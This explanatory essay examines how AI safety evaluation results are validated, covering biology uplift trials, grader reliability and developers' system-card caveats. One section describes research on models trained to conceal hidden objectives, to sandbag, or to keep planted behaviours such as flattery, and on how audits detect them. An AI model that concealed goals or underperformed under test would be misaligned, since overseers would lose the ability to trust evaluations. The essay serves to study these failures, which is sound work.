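# Reporting and using AI safety evaluation results that cannot yet be validated

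## What is a safety evaluation, and when does its result count as validated?

AI safety evaluations test whether an AI model can cause serious harm, whether it tends to, and whether its safeguards work. Developers run them before and after they release a model, publish many of the results, and use them to decide how to protect the model or whether to release it at all. A result describes how a model behaved on a particular set of tasks, but the decision usually depends on a broader question, such as whether strangers could use the model to build a weapon. Validating a result means showing that it is good evidence about that broader question. Developers often publish and act on results before anyone has finished validating them.

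A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers help it do its best. Testers want an upper bound, so they work on elicitation, which means the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began to release in September 2026, without production safeguards on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, where a model must turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. It reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from 78.5% and 30.3% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. It runs tests of ordinary safety behaviour at the lowest setting, because that is closest to what most users get.

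A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when nobody pushes it towards a particular result. One design is the honeypot, in which testers give the model an apparent opportunity to misbehave and watch whether it takes it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a honeypot evaluation, and six days after publication OpenAI added a caution to that part of the card: the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. (A model may also recognise the test, which is a problem of its own.)

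A safeguard evaluation tests whether the barriers between a capable model and a harmful outcome hold. One of those barriers is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. For Astra, OpenAI collected difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers, who deliberately attack a system to find its weak points. It then checked whether the model handled unsafe requests safely and whether it needlessly refused harmless ones.

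Developers report most of these results in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. Risk reports are broader and use several kinds of evidence to argue how large a risk is. In its first Risk Report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic assesses how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their capabilities and the protections in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a section on what these reports should contain and how outsiders should review them.

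Both kinds of document refer to danger thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a developer's own rules call for stronger protection. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original version of Anthropic's policy as a series of capability levels, the mitigations that each would require, and a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put the mitigations in place in time. Developers tend to define thresholds by what a model could bring about in the world. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, for instance, refers to AI doubling the rate of progress, and in April 2026 Anthropic published a clearer definition after readers questioned the wording. No test directly measures a doubling of the rate of progress, so someone has to infer it from scores on tests of other things.

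### Construct, reliability and validity

Psychologists and educational testers have argued about inferences of this kind for a century, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. A construct is the property that testers want to measure, such as the ability to help a novice make a pathogen. Reliability is the degree to which repeating the test or changing the grader gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a result. To measurement theorists, validation means gathering evidence for or against that interpretation and use. The term can mislead because engineers also use it in a narrower sense, which Schwartz, in *Measuring What Matters*, compares to checking answers against an answer key.

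A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while its tasks systematically miss part of the construct it is meant to measure. Agreement between graders can also make a test look better than it is. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) had a language model grade 54 outputs and compared its grades with Reynolds's own labels. The two agreed on 66.7% to 98.1% of outputs, depending on the type of label. But most outputs had the same label, so a grader who always chose the most common one would have done about as well, and the model never gave the matching grade to the outputs Reynolds had marked as risky. This was a very small pilot with one human labeller, but it is still a reason to be cautious about agreement figures, since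 dangerous outputs are usually rare.

Most measurement theorists apply the word "valid" to the inferences drawn from a test's results, not to the test itself. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, issued jointly by three American professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME), attaches validity to the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl had made the point in 1955, in a line that *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

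How much support Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench needs depends on how it is interpreted. It needs little further support as evidence that the model can write attacks for the vulnerabilities in this set, but much more as evidence that the model can do the same for vulnerabilities that were not in its training data, because that data may have included the historical ones in the test. OpenAI had this concern and built a second version of the test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months.

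How a score is used matters as much as how it is interpreted. Reynolds offers the benchmark for diagnosing faults in test items, graders and model behaviour, but rules out using it to certify a model for deployment or rank vendors, since each of those uses would need its own evidence. Some theorists would prefer separate words for what a score means and whether a use of it is justified. Shepard (2016) defends the joint definition because researchers have to study a test's adequacy for specific purposes. The joint definition seems more practical for safety testing, since the same interpretation of a score can be good enough to order more tests but far too weak to justify a release.

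### From a measurement to a claim

Salaudeen and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The evaluator first names the object of the claim and decides whether it is a criterion, which people can observe directly (accuracy on the questions in a given textbook), or a construct, which they cannot (mathematical reasoning). The evaluator then states the claim in full, so that readers can see whether it concerns the thing measured or something else. After that, the evaluator gathers evidence, and the further the claim is from the measurement, the more evidence it needs. Stanford HAI's brief for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), summarizes the procedure as asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

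The evidence comes in several kinds:

- Content validity concerns coverage: whether the tasks include all the cases that matter for the claim, or only those that are easy to test.
- External validity concerns whether the result holds in settings other than the one in which testers obtained it.
- Criterion validity concerns whether the score agrees with an outside standard that people already trust, or predicts a later outcome.
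- Construct validity concerns whether the test captures the intended construct and nothing else. Scores should agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent evidence) and come apart from measures of different ones (discriminant evidence).

Every claim needs content and external validity. Criterion validity matters most when testers measure one observable thing and make a claim about another. Construct validity matters most when the claim is about a construct or depends on one. Salaudeen and colleagues add consequential validity, which concerns the real-world effects of acting on the result.

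Construct validity is the hardest of these to establish, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that it has received little attention in AI evaluation. Benchmarks that share a label may not measure the same construct. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared several "agent safety" benchmarks with a separate measure, models' resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Scores on AgentHarm were strongly associated with jailbreak resistance (+0.72), while scores on R-Judge and InjecAgent showed no significant association (−0.11 and +0.21). The AgentHarm result is uncertain too, because its uncertainty interval extends below zero if two models with missing results are each given a safety score of 0.90. Still, if the three benchmarks were averaged into one safety score, it would be hard to say what that score measured.

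### An example: errors in laboratory protocols

Suppose testers insert errors into published laboratory protocols and ask a model to find the errors. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Steph Batalis (2026) uses this example to argue that success on such a test is not direct evidence that the model can help a user troubleshoot a failed experiment.

Developers run such tests as part of their safety work. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes BioLP-Bench, in which a model must find the mistake in a lab protocol that would make the experiment fail, and ignore harmless changes to the text. The protocols cover 11 techniques, including PCR and viral infection, and another model grades the answers. Meta's model scored 17.7%, and the best of the four models compared, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 25.0%. A much stronger model might score 90%, which raises the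 question of what its developer could claim.

The claim closest to the test is that the model finds errors which testers insert into protocols like these. This claim is about a criterion that the test measures directly, so only content and external validity remain to be shown. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) inserted four types of error into protocols and asked models to name the type. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 69.8% of protocols with a deleted step, but on only 37.0% of those with an instruction made vague, so a test built mostly from deletions would have overstated the model's ability to find errors. A model that has read the published original may also notice that the text has changed without understanding why the change would ruin the experiment, so a claim about unpublished protocols needs a test on unpublished protocols.

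A stronger claim is that the model can help someone fix a failed experiment. That person starts with dead cells or a blank gel, and quite possibly a protocol with no errors. The cause may be an old reagent, clumsy handling, or both. The person also has to describe the problem well enough for the model to help, then carry out its advice.

Several studies provide part of this evidence. Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 259 protocols containing errors made by teams in the iGEM biology competition. The model named the type of error less often than it had with inserted errors (43.6% against 50.8%), but its repairs scored slightly higher (39.5 against 35.9 out of 100). There was stronger evidence that the two skills overlap: a system built on the same model improved from 54.4% to 76.8% on the natural errors once it could consult lessons drawn from inserted ones. This is modest criterion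 evidence, because language models did most of the scoring of repairs and the natural errors were still only errors in written protocols.

For OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online. They then invented realistic mistakes in carrying them out and described the failed outcome of each. Every model in that comparison, all of them now old, scored below 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 human experts. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead built 149 tasks from changes that scientists had actually made to published protocols during their work. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 59.2%. These tasks, however, test the ability to adapt a protocol to a new experiment, not to find out why one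 failed.

Nobody in these studies repeated a failed experiment using the model's advice to see whether it then worked. To test the claim directly, researchers could give a model to some people with failed experiments and not to others, then count how many experiments each group rescued. If they did this with models of different strengths, they could also learn whether the cheap error-spotting score predicts the number of rescues. If it does, a developer could use the cheap test in place of the expensive one with some confidence.

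The boldest claim is that the model raises the risk of an attack. Tests of this kind already contribute to judgements about danger. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant lists TroubleshootingBench and ProtocolQA, another test on laboratory protocols, under its assessment of biological and chemical capability. But even a proven ability to rescue experiments would leave most of the claim unsupported. The developer would also need evidence that the help extends from harmless organisms to dangerous ones, and from trained scientists to the people who might attack. It would need to know whether those people would have failed without the model, and whether laboratory failures are what stops them, since they must also obtain materials and release the agent. It would also have to account for safeguards, which may block the help, and for the number of people who would try. No single test score can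 establish all this. The claim needs an argument with separate evidence for each step, and a risk report is the natural place for it.

### Four states of validation

A result can stand in four different states with respect to a given use, and people often confuse them.

A result is validated for a particular use when the evidence is good enough given what is at stake. Salaudeen and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree. They would ask for stricter evidence for a claim about medical triage than for one about puzzle games, and would also ask for the triage result to be independently replicated. The error-spotting score could be validated fairly easily for comparing how well models spot inserted errors.

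A result may be not yet validated, meaning that researchers lack the evidence but know how to get it. The claim about rescuing experiments is an example.

Showing that a result is invalid requires evidence against the interpretation given to it. If the imagined model's score were much lower than 90% on unpublished protocols of equal difficulty, the 90% would be invalid as a measure of general skill at finding errors. A weak or non-significant correlation across about twenty models, like those for R-Judge and InjecAgent, is not enough to show invalidity.

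A result may also be impossible to validate with present methods. For example, researchers cannot stage biological attacks to see whether a model's score on a protocol evaluation predicts them. They can test some of the steps between the score and an attack, but must rely on judgement for the rest.

A single scale of quality can hide these differences. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of studies on whether AI systems might escape human control, grades validity as reasonable, to be treated with caution, or insufficient. "Insufficient" could describe either a study whose interpretation nobody has checked or one whose interpretation failed a check. An unchecked warning may be worth a follow-up experiment, but a decision-maker should stop relying on an interpretation that has failed its check.

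A provisional result is one that a developer reports or uses when no one has yet shown that the test is valid for that purpose. The term includes results that nobody can validate with current methods, but not interpretations that evidence has already refuted. Because validity depends on the use, the same score can be settled for one use and provisional for another. The imagined 90% would be settled as a measure of how many inserted errors were found, but provisional as evidence about attacks.

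## Why can many safety evaluations not be validated yet?

Provisional results are common. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 published safety benchmarks. They searched the main machine-learning, language-processing and fairness conferences and a preprint library for papers that mentioned a benchmark together with a word such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". They manually removed papers that did not introduce a safety benchmark, then recorded which risks each remaining benchmark covers, how it scores them, and what links the scores to the real world. A second author checked each entry. They had stopped seeing new patterns after 160 benchmarks and continued to 210 to make sure.

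Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for risks that people already understand and can define in advance, for example with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. Scores in 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on the share of passes and failures, so a mild insult and a recipe for poison could each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Few benchmarks link their scores to any outside measurement. If a model's toxicity score falls by half, for example, usually nobody has checked whether its users encounter half as much harm.

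Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand, so they treat their exact counts as indicative. They also define safety broadly enough to include bias and privacy, so the percentages do not directly apply to developers' own tests for weapons or loss of control. Public tests for loss of control may be even scarcer. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities in the EU AI Act's taxonomy and found none about self-replication or evading human oversight.

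Validation is sometimes missing because evaluators neglected it, and more careful work would fix that. But even careful evaluators face obstacles that are much harder to remove.

### No outcome to compare the score with

The most direct way to validate a score is to compare it with the outcome it is supposed to predict. For everyday harms this is roughly possible. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests, taken from a public collection called WildChat. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, refused similar shares of test requests for sexual content (80.6%) and test requests about violence or extremism (84.8%). But requests for sexual content are far more common, so an estimated 1.15% of all queries ask for sexual content and are not refused, compared with about 0.12% for violence or extremism.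 (These figures are from the paper's appendix; a table in the main text swaps the two refusal rates.) WildChat is not a representative sample of users, but even a rough estimate of how often people ask shows a difference in exposure that is not visible from the refusal rates alone.

A similar estimate for copyright combines a model's failure rate with the frequency of relevant requests, the rate of lawsuits and the size of damages. The expected cost is about $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. This figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but some kind of record was available for every input.

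There is no comparable record for attacks with a pathogen that an AI model helped to make. Waiting for real attacks would be terrible and would provide little evidence. Suppose a model doubled the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 2%. Over fifty years, we would expect on average one attack at the higher rate and half an attack at the lower rate, so it would be hard to tell the two rates apart from the historical record. Validation is also difficult because developers act on test results. If a high score leads a developer to add safeguards and no attack follows, the score may have been misleading, or the safeguards may have worked.

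Experts have to judge how evaluation results relate to real-world harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future experiment in which AI made novices five times as successful at laboratory work with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecast connects something measurable to the outcome people care about, but nobody can check the connection.

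### When does failing a proxy task show that a model is safe?

Since testers cannot set a model the dangerous task, they set a proxy task that is safe or cheap enough to run. If the model fails the proxy, the developer infers that it would fail the real task too. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what this inference requires. Any model able to do the dangerous task must also be able to do the proxy. The testers must also have elicited the model's best performance. Otherwise they know only that the model did not do the proxy, not that it cannot.

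Consider BioLP-Bench, the test on which Meta's model found the mistake in 17.7% of laboratory protocols. Suppose a developer argued from a score like this that its model could not help a novice produce a virus. For the argument to work, every model that could help a novice would have to score well on BioLP-Bench, and there are several ways in which one might not:

- The novice might abandon the broken protocol for another one that works, in which case nobody needs to find the mistake.
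- The model might be poor at spotting an error in a text but good at working out what went wrong once the user describes the failed result. The LabCompiler results hinted that these two skills can come apart.
- A score of 17.7% is low, but it is not zero. A patient novice might get enough help from a model that is right about one protocol in six.

So a low score on this test is only weak evidence of safety. A step that no attacker could avoid would be a better proxy, but to identify one, testers need to know the possible routes at least as well as attackers do. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators with enough expertise might know them that well for human misuse. They do not see how anyone could justify assuming the same for an AI system acting on its own, which might succeed by a route that no human would take.

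The condition is stricter than most decisions require. A developer often only needs to know that most models capable of the dangerous task would pass the proxy. But to estimate that proportion directly, testers would need a set of models known to be capable of the task, and they have no safe way to identify them.

Developers also use tests to predict what future models will be able to do, which requires further assumptions. They look for precursor abilities that should appear before the dangerous one, and they assume the gap between the two is long enough for them to notice and stop. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators have no track record of such forecasts and may not have many generations of models in which to build one. They would still run the tests, but they object to using the results as an argument for safety when nobody has justified the assumptions.

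### Trials with people are slow

A warning based on a proxy task requires the opposite assumption, that success on the proxy implies success on the real task. This looked plausible for biology in early 2025. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay from METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems' capabilities. The essay's author then helped run a randomised trial to test whether novices could turn this kind of knowledge into laboratory work.

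Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no protocols, and chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

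The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded at all three, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better at cell culture, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

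The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people finished than they expected. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial, and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with slight harm and with more than a doubling. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, which makes some benefit likely.

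The top of the interval is probably the most useful number for a safety decision. It suggests that mid-2025 models did not make novices of this kind three or four times as successful at such tasks. That conclusion is narrow because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

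The trial also gives a reason to be careful with expert forecasts, the usual substitute when no outcome can be observed. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were too high, and the large effect the participants expected did not appear.

It is unclear how far these results apply to later models. The trial began in June 2025 with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. When the paper came out in February 2026, even the newest of these models was six months old.

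Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. This makes it harder to assume that the original result still holds. Better models might have changed little if the main barrier had been the novices' lack of hands-on skill, but bad advice was part of the problem, so newer models could well help more. However, accurate advice is only a proxy for success in the lab, and these comparisons did not measure how many novices would succeed with it.

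Computer-based studies are quicker than laboratory studies, but they don't test laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. A model's high benchmark score can therefore overstate how well a novice using the model will do on a computer, and overstate even more how well the novice will do in the laboratory. The two studies used different tasks and measures of success, so we can't tell from their results how large either overstatement is.

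The obvious next step would be to repeat the laboratory trial with roughly four times as many people. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the control group's 6.6% success rate requires about 320 people per group. A single trial of any size would still give only one point on the curve that relates benchmark scores to real uplift.

### Nobody has a stock of models known to be misaligned

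Some tests are meant to detect misalignment, meaning goals or habits that a model's developer did not intend. Ideally, one would validate such a test by running it on many models known to be misaligned and many known to be sound, then measuring its detection rate (the share of misaligned models it catches) and its false alarm rate (the share of sound models it flags). No such collection of models exists. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that the truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown, and that other differences between models are hard to control for.

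Researchers therefore train models to have a known flaw and check whether an audit finds it. In an influential 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. This was good evidence that an audit can uncover a concealed objective, but little evidence of how often audits succeed. Even if we treat the teams as four independent attempts, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same flaw in the same model. Success also depends on what auditors can access. In a separate auditing game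 about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, prompting the models and reading their replies was not enough to identify the sandbaggers.

Human teams cannot repeat an audit once they know what was hidden in the model. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI agent as the auditor and building 56 models for it to investigate. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained each model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. The agent had ten guesses per model, and an audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

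The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Averaged over the auditing tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in only 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned the same behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training. Some tools that helped with the easy models made the agent worse on the hard ones. A detection rate from such a test is therefore specific to the combination of audit, flaw and training method used, and nobody knows which combination best represents a flaw that arises by accident.

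Researchers also cannot use AuditBench to measure a false alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted flaw. Some evidence suggests that false alarms would be a problem. One tool, which alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, often led models to claim misalignment they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

Planting a flaw can damage a model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden decision rule. Relative to the original model, these models scored 85.7% on conversation quality and 46.7% on how natural their written reasoning looked. Retraining with a different method recovered much of the loss. By the paper's count, none of eleven earlier projects had fully measured whether the altered models could still hold an ordinary conversation.

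This damage can distort an audit by making planted flaws either harder or easier to find. In a second collection of 19 models, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is likely to produce. The planted quirk showed up more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), so damage may have made some flaws harder to find. But training on documents also left traces in some models' internal activity that made the planted topic easy to identify. These are only correlations in small models, but they are enough reason to doubt a detection rate that has not been adjusted for these effects.

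A detection rate measured on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their planted flaws may be easier to find, since narrow training changes a small part of a model, while a natural flaw might be spread more widely. Researchers also can only plant flaws that they have thought of. Planted-flaw tests seem most useful for comparing auditing methods and exposing weak ones. If a method repeatedly misses planted flaws in otherwise undamaged models, there is little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in a real one. A method that finds them has passed a necessary check, but estimating the probability that a model is sound from a clean audit would still require guessing the method's detection rate for natural flaws.

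### Who checks the grader?

In AuditBench, another AI model decided whether the agent's guesses were right. Many safety evaluations use AI graders because human grading is slow and expensive. Evaluators then need to validate the grader too, usually by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts on a sample of outputs.

The samples used for validation are often small. Yu and colleagues built an example benchmark on how models respond to teenagers with mental-health problems, and used an AI to grade all the responses. The grader agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. With so few items, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. Most disagreements arose where the expert had inferred a meaning the text did not state. This pattern matters more than the percentage, because a grader that misses implied meanings will make the same mistake however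 many responses it grades.

Raw agreement can also flatter a grader, as it did in Reynolds's pilot. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, for two raters who both score every item:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose an expert and an AI grader each mark 10 of 100 outputs as dangerous, and they agree on 90 of the 100. By chance they would agree on 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Because each marked 10 outputs, the ten disagreements must be five harmless outputs that the grader flagged and five dangerous ones that it passed, which is half of those the expert considered dangerous.

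Krippendorff's alpha suits designs with missing ratings, a changing number of raters, or scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes a minimum alpha of 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 where the scores decide whether a system is deployed. These cut-offs are one author's proposals, and experts can meet any cut-off and still share a mistaken view of what is dangerous. Many studies do not report enough to apply a cut-off at all. Of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), 26 reported no statistic that corrects for chance agreement. The author chose those papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

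Tests of agents can go wrong in more ways. The tasks may be faulty, the simulated users may behave unlike real ones, and the grader may misjudge the result. *Measurement Without Validity* treats these as three stages in a simple model, where the validity of the whole test is at most the product of the validity of each stage. If the stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the whole test keeps at most 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75).

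The paper offers this as a rule of thumb, and the 42% should not be taken literally. The model assumes that errors at different stages are independent. If the same company's models write the tasks, play the users and grade the results, they may share a blind spot, and the true figure could be lower. Errors can also partly cancel, as when a harsh grader offsets easy tasks. It is also unclear whether task quality and the agreement between two graders are fractions of the same thing.

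The individual faults are better established than the formula. On the retail tasks of τ-Bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, changing the AI model that played the user shifted agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the benchmark's airline-booking tasks. This kind of fault would be easy to miss in a safety test, because an agent that does nothing also does no harm. Running a do-nothing agent through the test first would be a simple way to measure how much of a good safety score comes from inaction.

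## How do developers report results they cannot fully vouch for?

A developer that doubts a test can still publish the score and tell readers how far to trust it, base its conclusion on other evidence, or stop running the test. Anthropic did all three in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, and it ran its main risk tests on Mythos 5.1.

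### Ways of hedging a result

The simplest option is to publish the score with a caveat. One of Anthropic's biology tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and still pass the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten viruses. Anthropic said it was increasingly concerned that such results are "not meaningful proxies for the likelihood of the designed plasmids being biologically viable" (plasmids are rings of DNA). The automatic grader can fail designs that would work and pass designs that would not, so the score may be too high or too low. Anthropic plans to drop the test. OpenAI later published a similar caveat about Astra's honeypot evaluation.

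Readers cannot tell from a caveat on one score whether that score is comparable with an earlier one. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had designed viable plasmids for seven of the ten viruses on at least one screening method. The newer model's count may follow different rules, so the two counts are not good evidence that the newer model is worse. The warning levels did change. In July, "high concern" meant getting past every screening method for at least one virus. In September, it meant meeting all five criteria for all ten viruses with every method. The September level is much harder to reach, and Anthropic's description of the test in the September card does not mention the change. By Anthropic's account, neither model reached even the "low concern" level.

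A developer can also present a score as a bound. For Opus 5's automated biology tests, Anthropic tried several versions of the model, including one without its harmlessness safeguards, and published the highest score on each test as "an estimate of the model's capability ceiling". Taking the highest score is a sensible precaution, but it is only a lower bound on what the model can do, since better elicitation might raise it.

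Elicitation can change a model's score a lot. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, collected several examples. METR got a score of 0.51 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks where Anthropic got 0.21, although Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it gave the model several attempts instead of one. Other researchers raised the score on one set of Meta's cyber tests from 5% to 100%. These models are old now, but a developer still needs evidence about its elicitation before it claims that a score shows the most a model can do.

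Sometimes a developer says that it cannot rule out a danger. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1, concerns models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon. In both cards, Anthropic wrote that "it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold," then treated the models as if they had passed it. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.221, and it exceeded Anthropic's mark of 0.80 on both of the longer tasks about acquiring a pathogen. But written tests were poor predictors of novices' success in the laboratory trial, so "may cross the threshold" seems about as much as these scores can support.

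Anthropic used a different label for a test of influence operations, in which a model tries to run a manipulation campaign by itself. In September, the version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic wrote that "we classify this result as inconclusive", because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are good, but in the summary of the July card, Anthropic reported without a similar qualification that Opus 5 had stayed "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation" on its influence-campaign test. Saturation makes only high scores hard to interpret, but simulated targets make low scores doubtful too. If a developer questions its tests only after alarming results, its overall picture of risk will be too reassuring, even if every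 caveat is correct.

### When experts decide, and when results are missing

Some conclusions depend mainly on expert judgement. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress in the field. In September, Anthropic assessed replacement mostly on its staff's experience of working with Mythos 5.1, which "does not seem close to being able to substitute for our Research Scientists". This evidence bears more directly on the question than any benchmark score, because the staff watched the model attempt the actual work.

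But nobody has validated the staff's impressions either. Anthropic's technical staff had earlier estimated that an older model, Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. METR, in findings that Anthropic printed in the September card, suspected this was an overestimate. An overestimate would make a model look more dangerous than it is, but staff could just as easily underrate a model they have not yet learned to use.

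Anthropic also gave staff impressions more weight than a test score. In CoBench, an internal evaluation, a model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5, but staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work, so Anthropic suggested that the lower score might be an artefact of the test. However, Anthropic also committed to a threshold that readers can check future scores against, stating that a model able to replace its research staff should score 85% or more.

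The judgement of outside experts matters most for CB-2, Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 had helped them, from 0 to 4, where 4 means help at the level of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2. With so few raters and so much disagreement, an average would depend heavily on whom Anthropic asked. Anthropic's better argument is that no expert has yet given any model a 4.

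Developers omit other results altogether. In July, Anthropic published Opus 5's scores on a set of automated AI research tasks but said that it no longer relied on them, because Opus 5 had passed the top human thresholds on all but two. In September, Anthropic wrote that "we have not run these automated evaluations for Mythos 5.1." Dropping the tasks that Opus 5 had passed loses little, because a model's success on them would not have shown that it was safe. The other two tasks could still have been informative. On one of them, which involves writing a compiler, Opus 5 had passed 80.91% of the complex tests, against a threshold of 90%. A result for Mythos 5.1 would have shown whether the newer model had reached that threshold.

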